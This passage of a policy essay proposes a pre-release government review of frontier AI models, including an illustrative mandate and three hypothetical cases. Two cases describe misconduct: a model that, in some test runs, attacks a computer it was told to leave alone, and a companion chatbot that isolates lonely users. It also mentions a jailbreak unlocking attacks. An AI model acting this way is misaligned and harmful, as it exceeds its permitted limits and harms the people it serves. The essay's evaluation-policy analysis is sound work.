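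Safety cases can also become a defence of a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI developers have even more reason to believe in their products. The reviewer should therefore run some tests of its own as well as assessing the developer's safety case.

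### Dangers outside the scope

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The deadline is good, but "enumerated" means the duty covers only dangers the bill lists. An evaluator testing for cyberattacks who noticed that the model encouraged suicidal users would have no duty under this clause to tell anyone, and a confidentiality agreement might forbid disclosure.

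A wider duty would add little work, because evaluators would only have to report the serious dangers they come across, not search for every danger. The mandate can limit false alarms by having evaluators briefly describe what happened and say whether they could reproduce it. The report should go privately to the developer and the government, because publishing a new way to make a poison would itself do harm. California's panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors, which could help outside evaluators who report something a company would prefer to keep quiet.

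### What follows from a finding

Current proposals differ most in who can stop a dangerous model. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes the strictest proposal, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and require government approval for other advanced models.

| Text | Who can stop a model | On what ground | If nobody acts |
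|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with the Commission able to intervene under the AI Act | The developer finds a systemic risk unacceptable | The model goes ahead once the developer judges the risks acceptable |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from one of three dangers | The model goes ahead |
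| California panel's recommendations | State officials | A developer refuses to contain a dangerous system | The model keeps running |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | The department has not approved the model | The model stays off the market |

The last column matters a lot when a reviewer is short of staff. Suppose a department can finish 20 reviews a year and developers submit 30. After a year, ten models would be waiting, and the newest would need about six more months to clear the queue. The Sanders–Casar approach would keep all ten off the market, including the harmless ones, while Anthropic's bill would allow all ten to be sold, including any dangerous ones.

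Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a good case for binding consequences in cyber, where the tests are most objective, because a voluntary review cannot restrain a developer who doesn't want to take part. A mandate could attach automatic consequences to the reliable tests and, for the rest, require a person to decide what happens and give reasons.

### Delay and political abuse

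The main objection to a residual clause is that officials could abuse it. An official allowed to examine any serious danger can always ask for one more test, and a few months' delay could ruin a small company. A government might also use the clause against a chatbot that criticises it. Former spies make a similar complaint about the loose rules for reviewing their books.

A severity floor like the one in California's SB 53 helps with this. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), uses the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident. An official would find it hard to argue that satire could cause harm on that scale. But the floor would also exclude the flattering version of GPT-4o, and probably Grok's sexualised images. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* has a similar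 limitation, because it restricts examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation.

Officials can also exaggerate a risk to meet the minimum threshold, so they should have to explain in writing how the harm would happen and what evidence they have. A court or appeal panel can then check their reasons. Time limits stop an agency from blocking a release by failing to decide. Appeals add delay and judges may not understand the science, but a developer can usually offer a restricted version in the meantime. The developer should not publish the weights until the appeal is over.

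The best protection is to separate the power to investigate a danger from the power to block a release. Testing for an unlisted harm might take a developer a few days, whereas a blocked release might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. It is therefore reasonable to let reviewers investigate on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before anyone blocks a release.

Safeguards in the mandate don't constrain officials who can suspend a model under a different law, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's bill deals with this by barring every federal agency except Commerce from seeking a suspension. That would make the government more predictable, but no other agency could seek one if Commerce were slow or under political pressure not to act.

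### An illustrative mandate

The following text is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and the numbers are starting points for argument.

1. A developer runs the agency's screening tests on any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological. It does this before its staff give the model access to the internet or to company systems.
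2. A full review takes place before release if a model reaches the screening level for any core danger, if the developer expects more than 10 million users, or if the agency's scientific panel gives written reasons to suspect a serious danger. The panel can also reopen the review of a released model. A material change requires a new review of whatever it affects.
3. The core dangers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and mass manipulation. The evaluator tests capability, propensity and safeguards where each is relevant. A government laboratory does the nuclear tests.
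4. The evaluator spends at least a fifth of its time looking for other dangers. It may test for any that could plausibly kill or seriously injure 50 people, cause $1 billion in damage or seriously harm 10,000 people within a year, counting all incidents together.
5. The agency reviews the core list every year. It can add a danger for 12 months by publishing its reasons, which creates a duty to test but no power to block. Permanent changes need 60 days of public consultation.
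6. The evaluator has 30 working days, starting when it has the release version, the version with the fewest safeguards, the reasoning of both and the developer's safety case. The agency can extend this once, by 15 working days, with written reasons.
7. The agency sets the thresholds, assigns a licensed evaluator and makes the decision. Developers pay into a fund that pays the evaluators.
8. Evaluators report any serious danger to the developer and the agency within 72 hours, whether or not it is on the list. No contract can prevent this.
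9. The agency publishes a scope statement with each decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
10. A model that reaches a core threshold stays unreleased until the agency accepts its safeguards. For any other danger, the agency can ask for changes and delay release by up to 30 working days. Only a court can extend the delay, on evidence of a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
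11. If the agency misses a deadline, the developer may offer the model from its own computers but may not publish the weights. An independent panel decides appeals within ten working days. The agency may not use this mandate to restrict lawful opinions.

### Three models under the illustrative mandate

Suppose a large company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and screening tests show that it is very good at hacking. The company learns this before its staff connect the model to anything important. In the full review, the evaluator finds that the model crosses the cyber threshold and that a jailbreak gets it to perform five kinds of attack. Older public models can already perform four of them. The agency lets vetted security teams use the model but holds back the public version until the company has blocked the fifth kind.

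The propensity tests are harder to interpret. In three of 100 runs, the model attacks a computer it was told to leave alone. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so if the threshold is 5%, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model has passed. The agency uses its extension for more runs. The mandate works fairly well for this model, mainly because good cyber tests already exist.

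The second model comes from a university spin-off with 12 employees. The company trained it on genetic sequences with 4 × 10²³ operations and wants to publish the weights. A cyber trigger would miss the model because it cannot write code. Anthropic's proposed trigger would miss it too, because the model used a twenty-fifth of the computing specified and the company is far too small. Under clause 1, the model gets a screening test, in which it proposes changes to a harmless virus and the evaluator compares them with published laboratory results. It does well enough to need a full review.

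Safeguards are the difficult part because refusals and monitoring are of little use once anyone can download and retrain the model. The agency would probably accept only access through the company's own computers, for researchers with verified identities. That would be a loss to vaccine scientists who need to run the model privately, and the company could appeal. Another company could avoid screening by using 9 × 10²² operations. Its model would then be reviewed only if the scientific panel knew about it and brought it into review.

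The third model is a companion chatbot built on somebody else's older model. It is weak at hacking and biology, but the developer expects 20 million users, so it gets a full review. The evaluator finds nothing in the core tests. During the open-ended part, which takes about six working days, a psychologist notices that the chatbot discourages lonely people from seeing their friends. The evaluator reports this within 72 hours and simulates several hundred longer relationships, and the behaviour keeps appearing.

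Nobody can tell from simulations how many people the chatbot would harm. If it seriously harmed one in 1,000 of its 20 million users, it would harm 20,000 people, twice the level in clause 4. A rate of one in 5,000 would mean 4,000 people, well below that level. The higher figure is plausible enough to justify testing, but a court would not block the release on that basis without evidence of deaths, serious injuries or huge losses. The agency can delay the release by 30 working days and ask for changes, but the developer can then release the chatbot unchanged.

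This limit follows from denying officials a general power to ban products they consider bad for society, and some people will think it far too weak. But the developer could release the chatbot only with a public statement of what the evaluator found, which parents could read and lawyers could use in court. If evidence of harm to real users then emerged, the scientific panel could reopen the review. The agency could also add emotional dependence to the core list for 12 months, which would require evaluators to test the next companion chatbot for it.
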